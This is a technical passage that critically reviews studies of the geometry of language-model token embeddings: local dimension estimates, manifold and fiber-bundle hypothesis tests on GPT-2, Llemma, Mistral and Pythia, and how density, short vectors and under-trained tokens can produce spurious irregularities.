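The limit is usually named after Eckmann and Ruelle, who described it in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (1992). They considered an estimator that pools the distances between all pairs of points. $N$ points form about $N^2/2$ pairs, so over a tenfold range of radii the estimated dimension can't exceed about $2\log_{10} N$, which is 9.4 for GPT-2.

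Measuring 498 dimensions over even a doubling of the radius would take about $10^{151}$ tokens. The slope of 498 does show that the neighbours of a typical GPT-2 token are nearly all at the same distance from it. A 498-dimensional surface would have that property, but so would many other arrangements, and 50,257 tokens are too few to distinguish them.

Quemy got similar results when testing another estimator, which uses the two nearest neighbours, on simulated data. Quemy placed clouds of points with known dimensions in a 768-dimensional space. For true dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80, the estimates were 5, 14, 28 and 45, so they were accurate up to about 15 and increasingly low above that.

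The dimension estimates of 10.5 for Llemma and 5.64 for Mistral are much less susceptible to this problem. At dimension 5.64, going from 150 tokens to Mistral's full vocabulary would widen the radius by a factor of 2.6. Uneven density, however, can distort both estimates.

### When density imitates dimension

The method assumes that tokens are equally dense everywhere on the token subspace. If they are not, the slope changes even though the dimension doesn't. Let $\bar\rho(r)$ be the average density inside the ball and $\rho_{\text{edge}}(r)$ the average density on its outer edge. Since $N(r)$ is proportional to $\bar\rho(r)\, r^d$, and its growth rate to $\rho_{\text{edge}}(r)\, d\, r^{d-1}$ with the same constant, the slope works out as

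$$\frac{d \log N}{d \log r} = d \cdot \frac{\rho_{\text{edge}}(r)}{\bar\rho(r)}.$$

The slope equals the dimension only if tokens are as dense at the edge of the neighborhood as inside it. The slope is below the true dimension for a token in the middle of a dense region, and above it for a token in a sparse region with denser regions further out.

A flat sheet could have 100 tokens per square unit within one unit of a given token and one per square unit everywhere else. The slope would then be 2 up to a radius of one unit, drop to 0.02 just beyond it, and climb to about 1 at ten units and 1.9 at fifty. By the 2024 rules, the curve's knee, nearly flat stretch and upward bend would suggest a stratum boundary, a gap and negative curvature, none of which the sheet has.

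Something like this probably affects the estimates for Llemma and Mistral. Robinson and colleagues found that the nearest 100 or so tokens were all equidistant from each of the two Llemma tokens they plotted. In Mistral it was about 150, and this seemed to be typical. They suspected an artefact, possibly from rounding of the coordinates, and started their fits at counts of 100 and 150 to avoid it. That removes the vertical part of the curve, but the equidistant tokens remain in every later count. If $H$ tokens lie at one distance and the others, further out, follow a clean power law with dimension $d$, then the slope at a total count of $N$ is

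$$d\left(1 - \frac{H}{N}\right).$$

With $H = 150$ and a true dimension of 12, the slope is 3 at a count of 200, 6 at 300 and 10.8 at 1,500. This could explain both the low dimension and the strong upward bend that Robinson and colleagues report for Mistral. To find out how much of either remains, they would need to subtract the equidistant tokens from the counts, not just start at a higher count.

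### The 2025 estimates at two radii

In 2025 Robinson and colleagues measured the slopes again, this time allowing the slope to change with distance and reporting separate estimates for smaller and larger radii. They also added Pythia 6.9B.

| Model | Smaller radius: quartiles (median in the middle) | Larger radius: quartiles (median in the middle) | 2024 median, non-numeric tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
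| GPT-2 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 | 498 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 | 5.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 | not measured |

The 2024 figure for GPT-2 is close to the new estimate at the smaller radius, while those for Llemma and Mistral match the new estimates at the larger radius. This is probably because Robinson and colleagues started their 2024 fits at 10 tokens for GPT-2 but at 100 and 150 for Llemma and Mistral. Most of the apparent contrast between GPT-2 and the other two models would then come from measuring them at different scales. At the larger radius, the medians are 14 for GPT-2, 11 for Llemma and 6 for Mistral.

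This undermines another claim from 2024. Dey and colleagues argued that Llemma is prone to overfitting, or fitting its training data too closely, because its token subspace has far fewer than half as many dimensions as its latent space. They found no such problem in GPT-2, where most tokens had a dimension above 384, half of the model's 768 latent dimensions. But at the larger radius, GPT-2's median dimension is 14, so by the same argument it would also be prone to overfitting.

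Llemma's value of 4,096 equals the number of entries in its embeddings. Robinson and colleagues don't explain it, but the most likely cause is a cap on the estimate. If the nearest 100 tokens are all at almost the same distance, the slope is close to infinite. Even a slope of 4,096 means that the radius grows by only 0.06% as the count rises from 10 tokens to 100. No shape in a latent space of 4,096 dimensions can have a higher dimension than that, so a program could reasonably replace any larger slope with 4,096. A cap would also explain why all three quartiles are identical, since uncapped measurements would vary. Mistral has equidistant neighbours too, but its median is only 48, so the choice of fitting range must also matter.

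The equal distances may come from the short vectors that inflated the global estimates in the previous section, rather than from rounding. These vectors lie at nearly the same distance from most tokens, so a cluster of 100 or 150 of them would produce the pattern in Llemma and Mistral. Such a cluster might also explain a small region of low dimension, made up of non-printing Unicode characters, that appears in both models. Quemy didn't examine either model, so this is a guess, but anyone with the embedding tables could check it by looking at the lengths of the vectors.

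### GPT-2 without its shortest vectors

Quemy did examine GPT-2, and the result is hard to reconcile with a local dimension in the hundreds. He ran the 2025 code on 4,000 tokens, with and without the shortest tenth of the vectors. At the smaller radius, the median fell from 507 to 41 when he removed them, and the share of tokens above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At the larger radius, the median barely moved, from 46 to 57. (These differ from the published 389 and 14. Quemy attributes the difference at the smaller radius to his sample and to the code's default fitting range.)

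The high estimates belonged to the vectors that Quemy kept, not to the short ones he removed. The removed tokens had a median dimension of only 14, measured with a separate estimator that uses twenty neighbours. Estimates were above 300 for 54% of the longest quarter of the vectors, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter. This is expected geometrically, because a long vector has many short ones at almost the same distance. When he removed the short vectors, the estimate fell for 93.5% of the remaining tokens.

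GPT-2's shortest vectors mostly belong to frequent tokens, and a tenth of the table is about 5,000 tokens, so removing them changes the set under study. Quemy's other correction, scaling every vector to the same length, keeps all the tokens but discards any information in the lengths. Although the two corrections have different faults, both reduce the median from 52 to 24 with the twenty-neighbour estimator. GPT-2's true dimension at small distances is still uncertain, because 24 and 41 both lie above the range in which such estimates are reliable, but the original medians of 389 and 498 appear to result from the short vectors.

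The contrast between numbers and other tokens might shrink for the same reason. GPT-2's numeric tokens lie close to one another, perhaps closer than any of them lies to the short vectors. If so, the short vectors would hardly affect them, and their median of 15.8 would be roughly right while the 498 would be too high. Quemy doesn't report numeric tokens separately, so we don't know whether their dimension would still be lower than that of other tokens after either correction.

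*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) provides some independent evidence that neighbourhoods differ, using a method without radii. For each token in GPT2-medium, a larger version of GPT-2, it takes the 1,200 nearest neighbours and counts how many perpendicular directions are needed to account for 95% of their spread. Tokens with low counts tend to have neighbours with related meanings, which fits the low dimensions of months and compass directions on the 2025 poster. The counts change with the number of neighbours and the 95% threshold, but this pattern persists. Because the method counts flat directions, its result can differ from the dimension of a curved surface (a circle has dimension one but would count as two). The counts therefore support a difference between tokens but don't establish strata.

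### Newer models

For newer models, Quemy's estimates are the regional ones from the previous section, made with the two-nearest-neighbour method.

| Model | Middle half of regional estimates, all tokens | Median region, shortest tenth removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11–12 | 11 |
| Gemma-4 | 9.8–11 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14–17 | 12 |
| GLM-4.7 | 36–47 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 36–45 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 241–388 | 43 |

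The estimate for Gemma-4 is the same either way because all its vectors have the same length by construction. At the other extreme is Qwen 3.8-27B, where 99.7% of tokens outside the shortest tenth have their nearest neighbour within it. Removing that tenth may not be enough to eliminate the effect of length, since the estimate is 42 after the removal, while scaling all the vectors to the same length lowers the estimate for the whole table to 25.

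In GPT-2's row, the regions have a dimension of about 11 even with the short vectors included, although the 2025 code gives most individual tokens a dimension above 300. Like the harmonic mean in the previous section, the regional method gives most weight to tokens with low estimates, so a large group of inflated estimates barely changes the result. A group of tokens whose dimension really was high would be just as hard to notice. Quemy estimated the dimension token by token only for GPT-2, so there is no comparable evidence on whether it varies between tokens in the newer models.

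## How do the tests for singular tokens work, and which tokens do they reject?

Local dimension is hard to compare between tokens because density, short vectors and the choice of radius can all distort the estimates. In 2025, Robinson and colleagues also tested each token separately. They counted its neighbours within a growing radius, as in 2024, and tested whether the slope of the resulting curve changed with the radius. If the slope changes, the token's surroundings don't look like a gently curved manifold of any dimension.

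### What the slope can do on a smooth shape

The tests rest on a theorem about volumes. Suppose that the token subspace $T$ is smooth and of finite extent, possibly with a boundary, and that it is a fiber bundle over a base $S$. Suppose also that it sits in the latent space with reach $\tau$. Let $V(r)$ be the volume of the part of $T$ within distance $r$ of a token. Theorem 1 says that each token has a transition radius $\rho$ such that

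$$V(r) = \begin{cases} O\!\left(r^{\dim T}\right) & \text{for } r \le \rho, \\ V(\rho) + O\!\left((r-\rho)^{\dim S}\right) & \text{for } \rho \le r < \tau. \end{cases}$$

The notation $O(r^k)$ means "at most a constant times $r^k$" when $r$ is small.

For a point on the centre line of the 2 cm tape from the first section, $\rho$ is 1 cm, because a larger disc extends past both edges and gains area only along the length. For this second stage, the proof projects the ball onto the base, where its volume can't grow faster than $r^{\dim S}$. The base never has more dimensions than the whole shape, so Robinson and colleagues conclude that the slope on a fiber bundle can fall but not rise as the radius grows. When they sampled random points from a narrow strip, the counts followed the predicted curve.

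A manifold without boundary is the case with no fibers, so the base is the whole shape, the two exponents are equal, and the slope stays constant.

Theorem 1 treats the tokens as samples from a smooth volume measure on $T$, a slightly weaker assumption than the constant density assumed in 2024. Density can vary gradually, since it hardly changes within a small ball, but an abrupt change can still bend the curve.

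Both rules about the slope are approximations, because the theorem only gives upper limits on growth. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1 and no irregular points, but its slope, measured with straight-line distances, rises from 1.02 at a radius of 0.5 to 1.10 at a radius of 1. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the radius $r$ is much smaller than the reach $\tau$, but the tests use any radius below the estimated reach.

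An edge causes a larger departure. For a point near the edge of a large flat sheet, the slope is 2 until the disc touches the edge. It then drops to about 1.64, when the radius is 1.6 times the distance to the edge, and climbs back towards 2 as the part of the disc on the sheet approaches a half-disc. The slope rises even though the sheet is a manifold with boundary, which the fiber-bundle hypothesis is supposed to allow. At a single flat edge, the rise is never more than half a unit in any number of dimensions, and it would take many tokens to detect. But a small rise alone can't rule out an ordinary edge.

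### Two hypotheses to reject

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that it tries to reject. Robinson and colleagues use two:

- The manifold hypothesis says that near a given token, the token subspace is a manifold without boundary, with a reach larger than the radii under test. Any change of slope counts against it, whether up or down.
- The fiber-bundle hypothesis allows a boundary and two scales, so a fall in slope is acceptable and only a rise counts against it.

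They test the fiber-bundle hypothesis twice, at a smaller and a larger radius, so each token undergoes three tests in all.

A token that passes may still be irregular. Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with a shape that isn't a fiber bundle, like a strip of tape that narrows to a thread. From a point on the thread, the slope starts at 1 and rises once the ball reaches the tape, so the test rejects. From a point on the tape, the slope falls from 2 to 1, as it would on an ordinary strip, so the point passes.

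A singular token can also pass. A point where several sheets of equal dimension meet has the same slope as an ordinary point. So does the tip of a cone, since the area within distance $r$ of the tip is proportional to $r^2$, just as on a flat sheet. With only a few dozen neighbours inside the permitted radius, noise may also hide a real change of slope. Robinson and colleagues therefore call a failure to reject "uninformative", and the fact that nearly all tokens pass doesn't show that nearly all are regular.

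A rejection shows only that something within the ball is irregular, so the token at the centre may itself be an ordinary point.

### From the embedding table to a verdict

For the token "ember" in Mistral 7B, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the straight-line distance from "ember" to each of the other 32,015 tokens, using all 4,096 entries of each embedding.
2. Sort the distances, and plot the number of neighbours against the radius on logarithmic axes, as in 2024.
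3. Estimate the slope at successive points along the curve.
4. Slide two adjacent windows along the list of slopes. At each position, use a t-test to compare the average slope in one window with the average in the other.
5. Keep only the changes at radii below the estimated reach.
6. Correct the results for the number of tests, and reject the hypothesis if the corrected p-value is below 0.001.

The t-test divides the difference between two averages by the random error expected in that difference. It uses this ratio to calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the slope had not really changed.

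Step 5 depends on human judgement, because Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by looking at the curves for a random sample of tokens. A smooth hairpin also shows a rise in slope, at a radius of twice its reach. A correct estimate would exclude that rise, but an estimate of more than twice the true reach would include it. They therefore say that the tests reject only manifolds and fiber bundles with a large reach. If the true reach is smaller than their estimates, a smooth manifold could still fit the data, but it would have to curve sharply.

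Step 6 uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits false rejections across many tests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests, the smallest has to be below $0.001/m$, the next below $0.001/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. If $m$ is 50,257, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.00000002, and the chance of even one false rejection across the vocabulary is at most one in a thousand. If $m$ counts only the tests on a single token, this limit applies to each token separately, and false rejections add up across the vocabulary.

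A home computer can run the computation. Each model took about 12 hours on a desktop processor without a graphics card, and nearly all of that time was spent computing the distances. GPT-2's table of distances has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 20 gigabytes at standard precision. Once the distances are computed, the tests take a few minutes.

### A sphere, a cusp and a lollipop

Robinson and colleagues also checked their tests on points from three artificial shapes: a sphere, a surface with a cusp, and a "lollipop" made of a line attached to a sphere. We can work out from simple geometry what a sound test should find on these shapes.

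The sphere should pass at every point. The part of the sphere within straight-line distance $r$ of any point on it has area exactly $\pi r^2$, until $r$ is large enough to include the whole sphere. The slope is therefore exactly 2, and any rejection is a false positive.

The cusp can be modeled as a thorn whose radius at height $z$ above the tip is $z^2$. At height 0.1, the radius is only 0.01. Very close to a point at that height, the surface looks flat and the slope is 2. At a distance of 0.03, the thorn looks more like a wire and the slope has fallen to about 1.3. The slope is 1.5 at a distance of 0.1, where the ball reaches the tip on one side and thicker parts of the thorn on the other, and it passes 2 beyond a distance of 0.2. Given enough points, the manifold test should detect the fall and the fiber-bundle test should detect the rise. Neither test should detect the cusp at the tip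 itself, because the area there grows as $r^3$ and the slope stays at 3.

On a lollipop, suppose that the sphere has radius 1 and 1,000 points per square unit, and that the stick has 100 points per unit of length. For a point on the stick 0.1 units from the sphere, the counts are:

| Radius | Neighbours on the stick | Neighbours on the sphere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
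| 0.2 | 30 | 86 | 116 |

From a point on the stick, the first doubling of the radius gives a slope of 1, and the second gives about 2.5, which is more than the dimension of either part. The fiber-bundle test is designed to detect a rise of that size. From a point on the sphere at the same distance from the junction, the stick adds only about 17 neighbours to the sphere's 126, and the slope rises from 2 to 2.2. Where two strata of different dimension meet, the test should therefore reject mostly nearby tokens on the lower-dimensional side.

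### How many tokens fail

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Share of vocabulary | Fiber-bundle rejections, smaller radius | Fiber-bundle rejections, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 | 0 |

Across the four models, the manifold test rejects 195 times in 164,543 tokens, or about once in 840. The fiber-bundle tests reject 23 times, or about once in 7,000. Robinson and colleagues write in their abstract that the fiber-bundle hypothesis is "frequently rejected", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. But even one real violation is enough to show that the whole token subspace is not a fiber bundle.

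The four models together have 13 rejections at the smaller radius and 10 at the larger, although the paper states that rejections are more frequent at the larger radius. That is true of Llemma and Mistral, which together have three at the larger radius and one at the smaller, but GPT-2 has more at the smaller radius.

Chance may explain many of the manifold test's rejections, depending on which tests the correction covered. With a threshold of 0.001 and no correction across tokens, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 (the actual count is 68), 32 in Llemma (33), 32 in Mistral (40) and 50 in Pythia (54). The smallest p-values are harder to attribute to chance. Eighteen of the 195 rejections have p-values below 0.00001, and chance would produce about two if the p-values are accurate.

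All 23 fiber-bundle rejections also appear among the manifold rejections, with the same p-values apart from rounding and one small discrepancy. It therefore seems that the tests share one measurement of how much the slope changed, and that the fiber-bundle rejections are the cases where it rose. If so, the slope fell in the other 172 manifold rejections, which are 88% of the total. A fall counts against a manifold without boundary but not against a fiber bundle, so something as ordinary as a narrow strip could explain most of the manifold rejections, including all of those in Pythia.

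In GPT-2's list, "laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice, with different p-values but the same notes on spelling. The list probably has one entry for each change of slope, so a token whose slope changes at two radii appears twice. If so, GPT-2's 68 rejections belong to 66 tokens.

### Which tokens fail

In GPT-2, "Xan" has the smallest p-value, about 0.00000003, followed by "chemist", "fry" and "laughable". The token with the smallest p-value is "clojure" (a programming language) in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia. Further down, the lists mix common words ("though", "inside", "chairman") with names ("Vladimir", "Gloria"), foreign words ("porque", "selon"), numbers ("1990", "120") and strings of punctuation.

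The tokens that fail the stricter fiber-bundle tests are few enough to list in full:

| Model | Smaller radius | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | laughable, nuance, dt, Mesh, affect, Thankfully, swat, Malaysian, Palestinian, wins, hedon, donor | Xan, aunder, Dri, ney, rodu, Insert, Ying |
| Llemma 7B | none | pax |
| Mistral 7B | änge | НО, monitor |
| Pythia 6.9B | none | none |

Robinson and colleagues observe that irregular tokens often begin a word or are fragments of one. Tokens that can only occur at the start of a word make up 45 of the 68 entries for GPT-2, 23 of the 33 for Llemma, 18 of the 40 for Mistral and 32 of the 54 for Pythia. But nearly every token in a vocabulary of this kind either begins a word or is a fragment, so the observation would hold for almost any random selection of tokens. Showing that such tokens fail the test unusually often would require comparing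 these shares with the shares in the whole vocabulary.

Several of the fragments are long words with the end cut off, such as "intoler", "perpet" and "subsequ" in GPT-2, and "carboh", "redund" and "ridic" in Pythia. Each can continue in only a few ways, which might give them unusual embeddings, but we can't tell from the lists how many similar fragments passed the test.

The rejected tokens barely overlap between models. Among the tokens that the lists spell out, only "assumes" appears for two models, GPT-2 and Mistral. Robinson and colleagues say that Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens, yet no spelled-out token fails in both. They take such differences as a sign that training leaves a distinctive mark on each model, which could help identify it. The lack of overlap suggests that a token's spelling and meaning don't determine whether it fails. But it is weak evidence for a distinctive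 mark, because two random selections of 33 and 40 tokens from 32,016 would almost never overlap either.

### "ember" and the other labelled points

The token "ember" has the second-smallest p-value in Mistral, about 0.000002. It is a fragment that occurs inside words such as "December", not the separate word for a glowing coal. It fails the manifold test but neither fiber-bundle test, which suggests that its slope falls as the radius grows.

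Robinson and colleagues plotted the neighbourhood of "ember" in three dimensions, using principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the points spread out most. They coloured each point by its p-value, and on their 2025 poster they labelled "ember" as a cusp. A token near a cusp would show a falling slope at first, as on the thorn, but so would a token on a narrow strip with no cusp nearby. The test result is therefore consistent with a cusp at "ember" but doesn't confirm that there is one.

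The other three points labelled on the poster ("P", ":" and "ly") are not on the list of tokens that fail the manifold test. Passing the test doesn't rule out a singularity, so they could still be singular, but the only evidence for that is how they look in the projection.

The poster illustrates the tests with the curves of "#", "$" and "¢" in GPT-2, beside labels for the possible verdicts. The curves show a changing slope, but none of these tokens failed the final test, which rejected 68 tokens in GPT-2.

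### Two separate arguments

Robinson and colleagues draw on two kinds of evidence against the manifold hypothesis, and it helps to keep them apart.

One argument against a single manifold is that local dimension varies across the vocabulary. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at the larger radius the middle half of Pythia's estimates runs from 2 to 145. This argument doesn't rely on irregular tokens. According to the poster, the published quartiles leave out the tokens that fail the manifold test, although these are only a tenth of a percent of the vocabulary, too few to change the quartiles much. But the argument requires accurate estimates of dimension, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt many of them.

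The other argument is that a few tokens have no well-defined dimension, because the slope changes within a distance where a gently curved manifold would keep it constant. This argument depends on the p-values and the estimated reach, not on the exact dimension or the rest of the vocabulary.

Varying dimension and singular points can occur separately. A sphere with a separate loop of wire is two-dimensional on the sphere and one-dimensional on the loop, but it has no singular points. Gluing two points of a sphere together creates one singular point without making the dimension vary. This separation also appears in the measurements, where Pythia has the widest spread of dimensions at the larger radius but no fiber-bundle rejections.

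Robinson and colleagues conclude from the varying dimension that none of the four token subspaces is a manifold as a whole. The irregular tokens lead them to conclude only that none is a manifold with a large reach, and that those of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral are not fiber bundles with a large reach.

The two arguments would be connected if the embeddings lay on a stratified space whose pieces meet. The tests should then detect the change in dimension, because tokens on a low-dimensional piece, close to where it joins a higher-dimensional one, should show a rising slope like the points on the lollipop's stick. GPT-2 is the best place to look for this, because its tokens for numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions have by far the lowest estimated dimensions, so a junction between them and the rest of the vocabulary should produce a large rise. But none of them is among the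 68 GPT-2 tokens that the tests reject. Perhaps they form a separate piece that doesn't touch the others, or no token lies close enough to the junction, or the difference in dimension is partly an artefact of the short vectors. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but they provide no evidence that the pieces with the clearest difference in dimension meet.

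## Could the rejections come from the method or from token frequency?

If Robinson and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the size of the vocabulary, chance alone would produce nearly as many rejections as their manifold test did. It is not entirely clear from their paper whether they made this correction.

### How far the correction reaches

They write in the caption to their main table that the p-values account for multiple testing, but they don't say whether the correction covers the whole vocabulary or only the comparisons within a single token.

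If the correction covered only the tests within each token, we can extend it across all the tokens in a model. The smallest p-value in a model must then be below about 0.00000002 for GPT-2 and Pythia and 0.00000003 for Llemma and Mistral. Only one of the 195 rejections survives, "clojure" in Llemma, with a p-value of about 0.000000004. "Xan" in GPT-2 narrowly misses the threshold. With a more lenient overall threshold of 0.05 for each model, seven survive: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia. "ember" is not among the seven, and only "Xan" also fails a fiber-bundle test.

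The published numbers are conflicting evidence about which correction Robinson and colleagues used. In four models with very different embeddings, the number of rejections is close to the expected number of false alarms, which suggests that they didn't correct across tokens.

The spacing of the p-values also makes a vocabulary-wide correction look odd. GPT-2 has 11 rejections with p-values below 0.0001 and 68 below 0.001, so raising the threshold tenfold gives about six times as many rejections. If these p-values already include a correction for 50,257 tokens, the uncorrected ones are about 50,000 times smaller. If the number of rejections kept growing about sixfold with each tenfold increase in the threshold, every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would have an uncorrected p-value below about 0.0001.

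But slopes may really change that widely. At the smaller radius, at least half of GPT-2's tokens have an estimated dimension of 389 or more. At the larger radius, at least three-quarters have an estimated dimension of 32 or less. If both estimates cover the same tokens, the dimension must fall from at least 389 to at most 32 for at least a quarter of the vocabulary, or more than 12,000 tokens. By the same reasoning, the slope falls from 4,096 to 14 or less for at least half of Llemma's vocabulary. A sensitive test for changes of slope should reject thousands of these tokens, but the test used here rejected 68 in GPT-2 and 33 in Llemma.

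The test may have missed even a twelvefold fall in slope because a correction across the whole vocabulary required very strong evidence, or because the slope estimates vary too much. Some of the larger radii may also lie beyond the estimated reach, where the manifold test ignores them. The published text doesn't settle the matter, but anyone could do so by running the released code and counting the p-values that enter each correction.

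We can also compare the p-values with what chance would produce. If every rejection were a false alarm, and the p-values were accurate but not corrected for testing many tokens, the p-values of the rejections would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.001.

| p-value | GPT-2 | Llemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B | All four | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 48 | 16 |
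| 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 33 | 13 | 14 | 21 | 81 | 66 |
| 0.0005 to 0.001 | 24 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 66 | 82 |

The p-values of the rejections aren't spread evenly. The lowest band has three times as many as chance would produce, and the highest has slightly too few. Llemma has only 5 rejections in the highest band, where chance would produce 16, so the close match between its total of 33 and the expected 32 is a coincidence. Either some rejections reflect real changes of slope, or the test produces very small p-values more often than it should.

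The direction of the changes is also hard to explain by noise alone. Random error around a constant slope would produce rises and falls equally often, but judging by the overlap between the manifold and fiber-bundle lists, only 23 of the 195 changes were rises. A general fall in slope across the vocabulary would explain the imbalance. The t-test divides the change in slope by the scatter of the slope estimates, so a token can fail because its slope changed unusually sharply or because its estimates happened to scatter unusually little. If slopes do generally fall, a token rejected for the second reason would have the same shape around it as thousands of tokens that passed.

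### Slopes that share their data

The t-test treats the slopes within a window as independent measurements, which they are not if they come from overlapping stretches of the curve. If each slope shares half of its data with the next, the average over a long window has twice the variance that the t-test assumes. A difference that appears to be 3.29 standard errors, the cut-off for a p-value of 0.001, is then only 2.33. Chance produces differences at least that large about once in 50 tests, which would mean about 3,300 false rejections across the four vocabularies.

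The actual total is 195, so either the overlap is much smaller or something else makes the test reject less often. A correction for multiple testing could do that, and so could the shape of the errors. If tokens are spread evenly over a surface of dimension $d$, the gap between the $k$-th and the next neighbour on the logarithmic scale,

$$\log r_{k+1} - \log r_k,$$

follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/(kd)$. The count rises by about $1/k$ on the same scale, so a slope measured across this single gap is roughly

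$$\frac{d}{E},$$

where $E$ is an exponential random number with mean 1. About one slope in a hundred is then more than a hundred times the true dimension, and the theoretical average is infinite. A single huge slope raises the average of its window, but it raises the estimated error too, so the t-test seldom rejects.

Measuring each slope across more neighbours makes extreme values rarer, but it also makes the slopes more dependent if the windows overlap. Extreme values and dependence distort the number of rejections in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on details such as window width. The practical way to find the true false-alarm rate is to run the whole procedure on points from a shape known to be smooth.

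### A reach chosen by eye

Robinson and colleagues estimated a reach by eye and excluded any change of slope beyond it from the tests. They acknowledge that the reach is hard to estimate from data, and Robinson co-wrote a 2021 paper on its instability.

One of their own illustrations shows how this limit can affect the result. The curve of "$" in GPT-2 changes slope at radii of 3.8 and 4.0, though neither change is significant at 0.001. The change at 3.8 would count only against a manifold, while the one at 4.0 would also count against a fiber bundle because the slope rises. A limit of 3.9 would keep the first change but exclude the second, and with it the evidence against a fiber bundle. The two radii differ by only 5%, but with a slope of 53, the value for "#", a ball of radius 4.0 contains 15 times as many tokens as one of radius 3.8.

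Choosing the limit by eye can also bias the p-values, which don't account for that choice. Someone who sees bends in the curves may set the limit just beyond them, and the test then finds bends in the same curves. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the limit on one training run of a model and testing another, or by reporting how the number of rejections changes over a range of limits.

A smooth but sharply curved surface, such as a hairpin, can also fail the tests. Robinson and colleagues allow for this in their introduction, where they define an irregularity as either high curvature or a singularity. They are less careful in their limitations section, where they write that "rejecting regularity does imply singularity". That would follow only if we had already ruled out every smooth surface with a smaller reach.

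### Do irregular tokens begin words?

A third of the entries in Robinson and colleagues' table of GPT-2 rejections aren't labelled as tokens that can appear only at the beginning of a word, although they summarise the rejections that way. They also describe Pythia's rejected tokens as nearly all fragments or short, meaningless sequences, but about 30 of the 54 are complete words, such as "reasonable", "collector" and "Austria".

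With so few rejections, any comparison with the share in the whole vocabulary is imprecise:

| Model | Rejections that must start a word | Share | Vocabulary shares compatible with it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 45 of 68 | 66% | 54–76% |
| Llemma 7B | 23 of 33 | 70% | 53–83% |
| Mistral 7B | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |

If between 54% and 76% of GPT-2's tokens carry the label, the list looks like a random selection in this respect. The share seems likely to fall in that range, because most English words follow a space and GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space to the word, so frequent words get tokens that can only begin a word. The share can be checked by counting the labeled tokens in GPT-2's public vocabulary.

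Llemma and Mistral can be compared without that count. If their token sets are identical, as Robinson and colleagues say, the label is equally common in both vocabularies. But it makes up 70% of the rejected tokens in one model and 45% in the other, a gap that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100. This is weak evidence of a difference between the models, and it counts against any general rule that tokens at the start of a word tend to be irregular.

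### Rare tokens and the clumps they form

Token frequency could produce irregularities even if the token subspace has no unusual shape. A model learns a token's embedding from text that contains the token, so training barely changes the embedding of a token that appears very rarely. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed ways to find such under-trained tokens from a model's weights. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

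Some under-trained tokens are a by-product of byte pair encoding. In the toy example from the first section, the algorithm creates "lo" and immediately merges every "lo" into "low". The token "lo" stays in the vocabulary although no training word uses it any more. GPT-2's "rodu", which fails the fiber-bundle test at the larger radius, may be a similar leftover from words such as "product".

How under-trained tokens come to resemble one another depends on the model. GPT-2 uses a single matrix both to read tokens and to predict them. When the model predicts the next token from a hidden state $h$, the gradient of the loss for the vector of token $v$ is

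$$(p_v - y_v)\,h,$$

where $p_v$ is the predicted probability of $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ really comes next and 0 otherwise. Training moves each vector against its gradient. For a token that never comes next, $y_v$ is always 0, so every prediction moves its vector a little in the direction $-h$. All unused tokens receive pushes in the same directions and can end up close together.

Llemma, Mistral and Pythia store their input embeddings separately from their output vectors. If a token doesn't occur in the training text, its input embedding receives no gradient from the prediction. The embedding may still shrink if training uses weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, an embedding that never receives a gradient shrinks to about 5% of its original length in 100,000 steps, so all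 such embeddings gather near the origin.

A clump of this kind can disturb the curve of a token that lies well outside it. Suppose a model with 4,096 entries per embedding has 150 tokens of length 0.05, pointing in random directions, and an ordinary token has length 1. Nearly all the short vectors lie at the same distance from the ordinary token, to within about 0.3%. If the ordinary token has 50 neighbours closer than the short vectors, its neighbour count jumps from 50 to 200 over a very small increase in radius. The slope of the curve is above 400 during the jump and then returns to its normal value. This can register as a fall in dimension in the manifold test, and most of the test's rejections do seem to be for such falls.

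The curve is different for a short vector inside the clump. Its 149 companions are at a distance of about 0.07, and there is almost nothing else until the ordinary tokens begin at about 1. The slope drops nearly to zero and then rises, which would violate the fiber-bundle hypothesis if the estimated reach allowed the test to extend that far. In both cases, the change comes from how densely the tokens cover the latent space.

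Robinson and colleagues don't separate density from dimension. In their review of earlier work, they associate high dimension with high density and low dimension with low density. They also report that the tokens with unusually low fiber dimension in Llemma and Pythia often contain whitespace or non-printing characters, which they take as a sign that the models are very sensitive to text layout. Low token frequency could also explain the result for non-printing characters, which are rare in ordinary text, but it wouldn't explain the result for common whitespace.

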